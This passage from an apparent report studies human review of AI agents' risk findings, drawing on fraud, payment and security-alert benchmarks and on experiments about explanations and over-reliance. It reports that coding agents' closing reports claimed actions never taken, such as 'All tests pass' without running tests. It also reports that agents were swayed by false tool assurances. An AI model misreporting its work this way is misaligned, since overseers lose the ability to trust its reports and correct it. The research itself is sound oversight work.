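| Victims' money lost, queue-aware rule | 22% | 31% |

Halving the team cut the protection from review by far more than half, because most alerts expire once they arrive faster than analysts can handle them. The queue-aware rule avoids this by sending fewer alerts, but the payments it doesn't send to analysts go through unreviewed, and with a full team it lost more money than the fixed rule. The timing of analysts' hours also matters. Under the fixed rule, 52% of alerts expired when the same hours were spread evenly over the day instead of following the flow of payments.

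PixSim's alerts come from a conventional statistical model, but a queue of an agent's findings behaves the same way. In the Harlow case the company pays by default, so if the review came late, it would lose its easiest way to recover the money from a real duplicate.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and level of risk. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. This at least makes the shortage of reviewers visible. Without a limit, reviewers cope with the extra load by checking less.

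### Explanations that make checking cheaper

A company can also try to make each check quicker. Vendors often offer the agent's rationale for this purpose, but theory suggests that many rationales won't help.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the answer easier than doing the task. Otherwise people have no reason to use the explanation, and some will accept the answer without checking it.

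They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the error.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not detectably change how often people accepted wrong answers. On large mazes, which took much more work to solve, it reduced over-reliance. A written version of the same route ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because participants had to translate it back onto the maze. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, as the theory predicts. In a small exploratory study, the route changed colour where it crossed the wall, and none of the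 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

A typical rationale resembles the written directions. It lists the supplier, amount and date as matching, and the manager has to find each item in the records. Two scanned invoices side by side, with the matching fields and the extra hyphen highlighted, would be closer to the route drawn on the maze.

However, the mazes were an unusually favourable case, because every wrong answer came with an explanation that exposed the mistake. The Harlow rationale's fault is that it leaves out the bank statement, so it contains no such mistake to expose. Highlighting the invoices would help the manager confirm that they match and might make her more confident in the wrong conclusion. The participants were also online workers with little at stake, so the studies are better evidence for the theory about effort than for what a professional reviewer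 would do.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, apply a similar idea to earlier experiments. Of 29 tasks on which researchers tested AI explanations, they judge that the explanation let people verify the answer in only five. In those five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In 21 of the others, including one on fraud detection, they didn't, and in the remaining three the AI's answer and confidence score were enough without the explanation. The pattern fits this idea, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known. Experiments that vary the evidence on the screen, covered in a later section, are a more direct test.

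### The argument that review can't save time

If checking work always took as long as doing it, a company could save time or have real review, but not both. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes this argument about police use of general-purpose AI.

Relins and Birks begin with older tools that produce a single score, such as the risk that a person will reoffend. An officer who uses one knows its error rate and adds context it lacks, without redoing the calculation. A language model, by contrast, writes the analysis that she would otherwise write. To find a mistake in it, she has to either know the correct analysis already, which makes the model redundant, or work it out, which is the job the model was supposed to save her. They conclude that promising both the saved work and the oversight is incoherent, and they recommend pausing operational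 use in policing until better evidence exists.

But recognising an answer can be much easier than finding it. 20,000 payments form almost 200 million possible pairs, and the manager who checks the Harlow finding has to look at only one. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science where finding a solution may take an exhaustive search but checking one is quick. There is also some evidence from a university security centre, described in a later section, that checking takes little effort in practice.

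How far the reply works depends on what the agent claims:

- "These two entries are for the same invoice" is cheap to check, because the manager can compare them.
- "Harlow has not refunded the money" takes longer. She has to look everywhere a refund might appear.
- "There are no other duplicates this month" is as hard to check as the original task, since she has to repeat the search.
- "Controls over supplier payments are weak" may be harder still. Every fact cited could be true while the agent left out the tests that the controls passed.

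The policing argument is strongest for claims of the last kind. Relins and Birks point out that an analysis can mislead through omission and emphasis even if every statement in it is correct. Fok and Weld also accept that most tasks don't allow easy verification. So the argument seems right about long analytical reports but too strong when applied to all review. A company can get more of the savings by asking its agent for separate findings, each tied to particular records, instead of an essay on supplier risk.

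An audit team could also redo a sample of 20 of an agent's analyses in full, estimate how often it goes wrong, and check the rest lightly. This saves time, but it gives assurance only about the agent's average performance. That may be good enough for short payment holds, which are easy to reverse. It's much harder to defend when the police act against a particular person based on a report that nobody checked in full.

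The duplicate-payment example also makes the reply look stronger than it is. A fixed program that strips punctuation from invoice numbers could find the Harlow pair without a language model, and Relins and Birks recommend using a narrow tool wherever one is enough. Companies have more reason to use agents for open-ended work, such as judging whether a set of contracts exposes them to a loss, and checking that kind of work tends to take a lot of effort.

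### Automation and the reviewer's skill

So far, this section has treated the reviewer's ability as fixed. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation erodes that ability. She was writing about industrial plant operators, who watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong.

She argues that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including the abnormal cases that are hardest to handle. Handling them takes knowledge that develops only through use and feedback, and an operator who merely watches gets little of either. The first generation of monitors can cope because they used to run the plant by hand, but their successors will lack that experience. Attention also lapses, since even a motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because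 people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the person who has to decide whether its decisions are acceptable has "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

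Parts of this apply poorly to risk findings. The manager doesn't have to stabilise a chemical process within seconds, and she can phone the bank. Errors aren't rare for her either, since 71% of the findings she reviews are wrong. But the problem of rare errors grows as the agent improves. If only one finding in a hundred were wrong, she might go weeks without seeing an error and would have little reason to expect one in the next finding.

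The loss of skill probably applies more directly. A clerk who spends years matching payments learns that banks return money when a supplier changes its account, and so knows to ask for the bank statement. A manager who has only reviewed an agent's findings may not know this. Catalini and colleagues call the wider problem the "Missing Junior Loop", in which companies automate the routine work that would have turned junior staff into expert reviewers.

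*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because agents produce more material than a person can follow, people take shortcuts in response, and they become worse at critical judgement as they practise it less. The paper cites studies of AI use in other kinds of work and reports from software developers who struggle to stay engaged. It is a position paper with no experiment that follows reviewers over time, so it does not establish how fast their skill declines or whether it declines in every kind of review.

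The paper adds a mechanism that was absent from the plants Bainbridge described. Developers often train or evaluate AI systems on people's approvals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi raise the possibility that if tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training will favour such summaries, which would make careless approval more likely. This can happen only if somebody uses the approvals as a measure of success. A company that never feeds its reviewers' decisions back into the agent would avoid it, but one that adjusts the agent's instructions by hand to raise the approval rate could produce the same effect.

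The paper also answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while a plan is under way. This is a good answer for someone supervising an agent as it works, but a weaker one for someone reviewing findings, because a finding with its records attached is fairly similar to a search result, and the reviewer can take her time.

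Both papers recommend practice without the machine. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. For the accounts-payable team, this could mean searching one week's payments by hand every quarter, which might also turn up duplicates that the agent missed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also recommend rotating reviewers between tasks, having them record their own view before they see the agent's, and planting known errors among the findings to test whether reviewers catch them.

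Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Planting errors among an agent's findings might likewise lead reviewers who know about them to reject correct findings. Planting only a few would do less harm but reveal less about the reviewer. With ten planted errors, a reviewer who normally accepts 30% of false findings would still catch at least nine about 15% of the time, and so could appear careful.

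## Tests of the agents: how often findings and their rationales are wrong

The duplicate-payment example used invented error rates. Researchers measure real error rates by giving agents cases with known answers and comparing the agents' verdicts with those answers. No human reviewer takes part, so the errors counted are the ones a reviewer would have to catch.

### A fraud agent that did worse than the score it was given

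*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested an agent that investigates suspicious payments, using data from PaySim, a simulator of a mobile-money service. The data contain 6.4 million transactions, of which about 0.13% are fraudulent.

Sharma's system starts with a classifier, a conventional statistical model that gives each transaction a fraud score between 0 and 1. An early version was almost perfect because it relied on a pattern in PaySim, where the change in the sender's balance matches the amount sent for 99% of frauds but only 21% of legitimate payments. Real fraud is unlikely to show this pattern, so Sharma removed the sender's balances from the data.

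The agent, built on the language model Llama 3.3 70B, investigated only transactions that the classifier scored between 0.2 and 0.8. It had four tools, which returned:

- the details of the transaction
- the classifier's score and the five features that affected it most
- the links between the two accounts and other accounts
- the distance from the transaction to the most similar known cases, two fraudulent and two legitimate

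The agent then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and write a rationale. It called all four tools in the same order every time and never escalated.

Sharma gave the agent 30 fraudulent and 30 legitimate transactions. The agent was right about 39 of them (65.0%). Treating every classifier score of at least 0.5 as fraud gave the right answer for 43 (71.7%). The agent and the classifier disagreed in eight cases, and the agent was right in two and wrong in six. Each time, the score pointed to fraud and the agent cleared the transaction because it was closer to a known legitimate case.

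One of these was a fraudulent withdrawal of 411,566.70 involving an account that had received money from nine different senders. In its rationale, the agent called the classifier's score of 0.677 "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious. It still concluded that the transaction was legitimate, because the withdrawal was closer to the nearest legitimate case than to the nearest fraudulent one. The rationale included the evidence against its conclusion, so a reviewer who only checked its facts against the records would have found nothing wrong. All six errors came with similarly coherent rationales.

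The gap between 39 and 43 may be due to chance. If the agent and the classifier were equally good, eight disagreements would split at least as unevenly as six to two about 29% of the time. The agent also had no independent evidence, since all its tools drew on the classifier and the data behind it. An agent that could read a bank statement the classifier had never seen would be more likely to improve on the score.

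### Disagreement as a reason to ask a person

A bank could send a case to a person whenever the agent and the classifier disagree. If both give yes-or-no answers, one of them is wrong in every case sent this way. The method doesn't depend on how persuasive the agent's rationale is or on the agent asking for help.

Sharma tried a narrower rule that sends a case to a person if the agent contradicts a score of at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule selected two of the 60 cases, and the agent was wrong in both. On the other 58, the agent's accuracy was 67.2%, still below the classifier's. Sharma designed the rule after looking at these 60 cases, so it needs a test on new ones.

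Sending all eight disagreements to a person would catch more errors, but even if the reviewer decided all eight correctly, the system would be right about only 45 of the 60 transactions, two more than the classifier alone. The agent and the classifier made the same mistake on the other 15. When both rely on the same data, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Searches that return nothing

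Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, studied agents that investigate security alerts. The researchers replayed the logs of a four-day staged attack and selected 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. Five types of agent, all running on GPT-4.1, could search the surrounding logs before dismissing an alert or escalating it to an analyst.

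The simplest type of agent, which made at most three searches and answered in one pass, dismissed the smallest share of the attack alerts, 40.4%. The worst type dismissed 70.2%. The simplest type escalated about 135 alerts, nearly all of them real attacks, but dismissed another 91 attack alerts. An analyst who saw only the escalated alerts would miss those 91 and think the agent was almost never wrong.

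Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. An agent that chose each search based on the last result dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches returned no records, and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. As with "no refund found" in the Harlow case, an empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. None of the five designs checked whether the agent had searched enough. Some attacks may be hard to search for and hard to recognise, which would account for part of the difference. But four of the five designs also retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though closing an alert usually ends the investigation.

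Asking agents to review their own work made the results worse. One type of agent corrected 16 wrong verdicts on review but overturned 79 right ones. Another, which wrote and answered its own checking questions, corrected 25 but overturned 132.

Comparing different agents was more useful. If a vote to escalate from any one of the five agents had been enough to send an alert to an analyst, analysts would have received 342 alerts (27% of the total), including 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%).

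Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA. One agent investigates and commits to a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA treats an empty search as a gap in the evidence unless it establishes a harmless explanation. It closes an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. In a second staged attack, it caught 19 of 20.

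The debate between agents may not be the main reason for the improvement. On a subset of 300 alerts, AIDA's investigating agent working alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same share as the full system. The other two agents mainly reduced false alarms.

Incomplete searches also limit a much newer model working on real records. In *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on GPT-6 Astra traced laundered money through 24 real cryptocurrency cases, starting from a few known transfers. It had one attempt per case and at most 50 rounds of queries. On average, 80.8% of the transfers it reported belonged to the case, and it found 59.7% of the transfers it should have found.

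These averages weight all cases equally, regardless of size. In the three largest cases, over 85% of the transfers the agent reported were correct, but it found fewer than 2% of the relevant ones. In the Bybit case, it should have found 199,518 transfers but reported 2,085, of which 94% were correct. It had seen about 2% of the relevant transfers when it stopped. The three cases contain about 98% of the laundering transfers in the test, so the agent found only about 2% of the total.

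### Another tool's all-clear

Risk agents often rely on the output of other software, which can also be wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how language models treat false output, using program code rather than company records. They took pairs of functions (short pieces of code) from real programs, each pair containing a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. The models received notes from an analysis tool and had to say whether each function was vulnerable.

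Liu and Gao falsified some of the notes. A false assurance stated that a flawed function contained a safety check it lacked, while a false alarm stated that a repaired function was missing a check it contained. The models had the code and could have tested either claim. The study covers 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. It cleared 79% of the repaired functions when the notes raised false alarms and 67% when they were true, apparently because an alarm led it to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of seven other models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

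When Liu and Gao had the DeepSeek model check each false assurance against the code in a separate request, it refuted 76% of them. During ordinary audits, it openly disputed them in only about 28% of its answers.

Changing the instructions did not reliably help. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify worked well on one set of functions, but the gain on a second set was small enough to be chance. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note didn't help. Checking the notes separately and showing the model which ones had failed worked best. On 300 new pairs, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by six percentage points, which could be chance.

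If accounting software wrongly reports that it has already checked a supplier for duplicates, a risk agent may skip that supplier in the same way. Company records could make the problem worse, because the evidence that the check wasn't done may be in a file the agent hasn't opened.

### Closing reports and what the agent did

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing reports with the logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions from developers' real projects. A typical session contained 59 actions, and the agent's closing report made four claims about them. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven, so a reader who has only the report can't reconstruct how the agent worked. The share of actions left out is not an error rate, because a short report has to omit most of them.

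The omissions also varied with how closely an agent followed its announced plan. Its report tended to match the log when it kept to the plan, and resembled the plan more the further it departed from it. A risk agent that behaved this way might plan to read the bank statements, skip them, and write its rationale as if it had read them.

Some claims had no support in the log. One report stated "All tests pass" when the agent had searched the test files but never run a test. Another stated that the agent had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such step.

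Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not draw conclusions about how common such claims are, because the language model they used to check claims against the logs was unreliable. They checked 99 claims by hand and judged 63 unsupported. The model had accepted 37 of those 63. They had selected the 99 to cover each type of verdict the model gave, so the share of unsupported claims isn't typical. But the model's errors are a reason for caution at any company that plans to have one language model check another's rationales.

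### Three ways a citation can fail

A finding's citations can fail in three ways, and software can detect some failures much better than others.

| How the citation fails | Example | What software can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record does not exist | The rationale cites invoice HP-2801, and there is no such invoice | Whether the record's number is in the system | Nothing |
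| The record exists but does not support the claim | "Harlow has refunded the payment" cites a credit note for a different invoice | Whether the names, amounts and dates in the claim appear in the record | Whether the record means what the agent says it means |
| The records are accurate but one-sided | The rationale cites both invoices and leaves out the returned payment | Whether the agent searched every source on a checklist, and whether a wider search finds conflicting records | Whether the checklist lacks a source, and what the evidence shows as a whole |

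In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) measured several of these failures in money-laundering alerts, using synthetic bank data and language models they do not name. In the simplest setup, the model received only the alert and some of the transactions. In another, the system also retrieved customer details, bank policies and similar past cases, and the model had to cite them by number. The full system added what-if tests, which reran the model with a piece of evidence changed or removed.

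| | Alert and transactions only | With retrieved records | With what-if tests as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to a record that exists | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited record contains the names and figures mentioned | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Removals of a key record that changed the output as they should | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |
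| Suspicious alerts that the system escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |

The model almost stopped inventing records once it had numbered records to cite, but unsupported sentences were harder to remove. If 12% of sentences fail the check and the failures are independent, about 47% of five-sentence rationales contain at least one failure. The check can also pass unsupported sentences, because a record can contain the right name and amount without supporting the conclusion.

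*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) describes a similar check for investigators who examine an agent's saved records after an automated transfer. Software tests whether the destination account appears in the user's request, finds the earlier records that contain it, and determines which of them the agent cited. This could show that an account number came from an outside email rather than the user, but not whether the email was genuine.

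To test whether a cited record matters, reviewers can remove it and run the agent again. If the agent reaches the same conclusion for the same stated reasons, the finding did not depend on that record. This test can't reveal evidence that the agent never retrieved. Torres and colleagues also require the model to list contradicting and missing evidence separately, but the model can cite only what the system has given it.

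Although 98% of the full system's citations were valid, 47% of the alerts it escalated were false positives, and it failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts. It did slightly better than a conventional model of the links between accounts, for which 54% of escalated alerts were false positives.

An agent can also be right without evidence. *FraudSMSWalker* (2026) tests agents that follow the link in a text message to a web page and decide whether it is a scam. An agent running on Qwen3.6-Plus gave 356 correct verdicts, but had gathered enough evidence to support only 56 of them. This was partly because agents tended to call things fraud, which also led them to flag ordinary login and payment pages. A company that measured only how many scams an agent caught would miss this, and its reviewers would have little evidence to check.

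### Few tests on real records or with analysts

Several of these studies used simulated data, which can make fraud too easy to detect, as the error in PaySim's balances shows. It can also make the task too hard by leaving out context, such as a customer's earlier explanation of an unusual payment. Two of the models tested, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, are far behind the best current models, which would probably make fewer errors on the same cases.

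Real problems are also much more common in most of the tests than in a company's records. Half of Sharma's cases were fraudulent, and 18% of the alerts in the main security test came from the attack. In that security test, AIDA wrongly escalated only about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. But if one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, about 92% of AIDA's escalations would be false positives at the same error rates.

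*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None clearly reported how long each decision took or what it cost. None tested calibration, for example whether cases that a model rates 80% likely to be fraud turn out to be fraud 80% of the time. Without these figures, a company can't work out which findings are worth a reviewer's time.

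Only three of the 18 had evidence involving reviewers, users or the quality of whole investigations, and one of those was an experiment on phishing warnings. Gabani selected and classified the sources alone and stopped adding to the count in May 2026. Companies may also keep results private so that criminals can't use them, although a later section describes a system in use at the bank OCBC. Sharma, Torres and colleagues, and Tsegai and colleagues all leave it to future work to test whether their agents' records help analysts make better decisions.

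## Experiments on judging a finding: evidence, explanations and verdicts

An agent can give its reviewer evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score, and a designer has to choose which of these to show. Researchers have compared the options in experiments, mostly on fact-checking, where they can establish in advance which of the AI's answers are wrong.

### Nine displays of the same fact-check

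The most detailed comparison is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini model gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority rating counted as the correct answer.

The AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, copied the most relevant quotes, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence. They took its most common verdict as its answer and the share of usable runs that agreed as its confidence. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Crowd workers who did their own research online were right 75.1% of the time.

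The AI did much worse when its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the crowd workers was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only these sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

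They then divided crowd workers into ten groups of about 72 to test what the AI could usefully show people about the doubtful sentences. One group worked without the AI's help, and each of the other nine saw a different selection of the AI's work. Everyone could still search the web.

| What the workers saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
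| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other two figures) |

The quotes helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, workers who saw them did much worse than workers with no help. This over-reliance cancelled out most of the benefit, even though the workers had read several warnings that the AI could be mistaken. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of similar experiments, also found weak and mixed evidence that general warnings change what people do.

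Search results without the selected quotes made no detectable difference to accuracy (68.7% correct), although workers took longer over them than over any other display. So the AI's selection of quotes seems to have mattered. A verdict with a confidence figure but no evidence also led to over-reliance, cutting the odds of a correct answer by about 30% when the AI was wrong. One group saw a "debate", in which the AI argued at length that the sentence was accurate and, separately, that it was inaccurate. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than people working alone. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest display, and some workers may have ignored it.

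All nine displays made the work slower. The quotes improved accuracy but took extra time, which matters to a team with a backlog.

Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered new groups double pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right. Workers who saw the quotes, reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on sentences the AI got wrong than workers who were offered the same bonus but had no AI. A bonus did reduce over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The results may differ because anyone who traced a wrong route through a maze was sure to hit a wall, whereas a fact-checker can work hard and still miss the error.

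### The same displays after practice

In a later round, Jain and colleagues used the same pool of workers, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Working alone, they now judged 74.1% of the doubtful sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. The quotes no longer made a detectable difference to accuracy, and the fullest display, with quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced it to 70.0%.

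The AI had not changed and was still right about only 60.5% of these sentences, so as the workers became more skilled, following it could lower their accuracy more. The researchers did not control who got how much practice, and the pool may have changed in other ways between rounds. But the result is a good reason for a company to repeat its tests, because a screen that helps new staff could worsen the same people's judgments a year later.

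People saw only the sentences the AI was unsure about. If the rates in the table held for other sentences, showing reasoning and verdicts would produce more correct answers than showing quotes alone once the AI's accuracy reached about 75%. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays did better than quotes alone where the AI was more confident. A company that sends its reviewers only the agent's doubtful findings therefore has a stronger case for hiding the verdict than one that sends them everything.

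### Links that most people didn't open

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 US adults eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, and half of these answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to three web pages, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to do their own searches.

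The last column of the table is a calculation that assumes people would respond the same way if only one answer in ten were wrong.

| What came with Theta's answer | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong | Correct overall, half of answers wrong | Correct overall, one in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
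| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. This agrees with the DeepMind results, in which evidence helped people tell good answers from bad, while an argument for the answer mostly made them agree with it.

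But sources helped only slightly, and about two-thirds of people who had them still accepted the wrong answer. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one got the answer right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it and whether the check changes their decision. A log that records only that a reviewer opened the invoice is a partial measure of checking and doesn't measure the other two.

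The mere presence of links also seems to have made answers more credible to participants. They were more confident in their own answers when links were present, including when Theta was wrong, and 29 of them wrote that they had rejected answers because there were no sources. An agent that always attaches citations would gain this trust even if the citations didn't support its findings.

Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction like this and 83.3% when it was consistent. Readers do notice some contradictions, but too few for a company to rely on them. Software could check much of the arithmetic in a rationale before a reviewer sees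 it.

The best display depends on how often the AI is wrong. When half the answers were wrong, as in the experiment, links alone did best. If one in ten were wrong, links with an explanation would do best. Links alone would still catch more of the errors but would also lead people to reject more right answers. They would be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer did more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This calculation is only useful for comparing displays. An AI that is right nine times in ten would be more accurate than any of the four groups. Participants had no feedback and didn't know how often Theta was right, whereas people who worked with such an AI for months would probably learn to trust it more.

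The questions also made the AI's errors unusually hard to catch. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the right one.

### Evidence on the same screen

People opened the evidence far more often in the experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). In it, 208 crowd workers each judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Half the verdicts were wrong. Each verdict had two evidence documents beside it in closed boxes, and participants could open each box with one click.

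One group of about 70 saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. A third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The evidence was easier to reach than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and the explanations referred to particular passages in it. The task may also have felt more serious. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, it's unclear which difference led people to open the documents. Putting the records inside the approval screen is still an easy precaution.

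The explanations led participants to read less. Participants who got no explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. Participants who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less.

Reading less did not measurably hurt their decisions. Overall, participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and the differences between groups were small enough to be chance:

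- 35.5% of wrong verdicts used with no explanation
- 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict
- 32.1% with an explanation of the AI's certainty

This seems to clash with Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations increase over-reliance. The results may differ because explanations do less harm when they quote evidence that the reader can check on the spot. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the explanation and the links came from different AI systems, and the explanation did not refer to the links. Warren and colleagues' groups were also too small to rule out a modest effect.

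Warren and colleagues' results also depend on how they measured reliance. "Do more research" is an easy choice when it creates no extra work for the participant, and it doesn't require finding the error. An accounts-payable manager who sent every doubtful finding back for more work would look careful by this measure but would soon have a large backlog. In early trials, the researchers had asked whether the claims were true and set no time limit. Participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

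All three groups had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself improved decisions. The other two studies compare displays with and without evidence. Sun (2026), who helped design the experiment, includes it as a chapter in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the two publications should count as one result. The thesis distinguishes between an explanation that readers find convincing, one that helps them decide well, and one that reflects how the model reached its answer. Approval ratings from reviewers measure only whether an explanation is convincing.

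Participants also used the AI's verdicts more often when its certainty figure was high (62.6%) than when it was low (46.5%), although the researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether the verdict was right. A confidence figure on a risk finding could sway reviewers in the same way without indicating whether the finding is right, unless the company has tested the figure's calibration.

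### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A designer can also require reviewers to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer. Reviewers then have to look at the case themselves, and they can compare the AI's answer with their own. This is an example of what researchers call a *cognitive forcing function*, which is any design that interrupts quick acceptance.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 online participants. For each photograph of a meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or first make their own choice, which they could then revise.

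When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion straight away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% across the three forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share of these cases in which people found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI found it in 49%, so forcing removed only part of the harm.

Forcing also didn't raise overall accuracy, which was 56% without it and 57% with it. If people caught more of the AI's errors but did no better in total, they must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise describe the result as less reliance on both wrong and right suggestions.

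Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who enjoy mental effort, as measured by a short questionnaire, improved the most with forcing but liked it less than the simple displays. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only in the few cases where they are likely to change the decision. They found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting or clicking.

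Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What*, a paper on the roles people give to language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, found that asking people to examine the assumptions in the AI's plan reduced over-reliance without adding mental effort. But participants thought a design based on what-if questions was more helpful, so a company that lets reviewers vote on which screen to use could easily choose the less effective one.

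If the manager decided first on the Harlow finding, she would see the invoices, payments and bank records without the rationale and say whether Harlow kept the money twice. She would have to do more of the work herself, so the agent would save her much less time.

Even if the verdict is hidden, the manager can infer it, because the agent sends her only the payments it flags. In the fact-checking experiments, people saw both accurate and inaccurate claims, so when the verdict was hidden, they had to judge for themselves whether a claim was accurate. To get the same effect, the company would have to mix in payments that the agent didn't flag. Adding one unflagged payment for every finding would double the 279 cases in the earlier example to 558, though the extra reviews would also check for duplicates that the agent missed.

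### From public facts to company records

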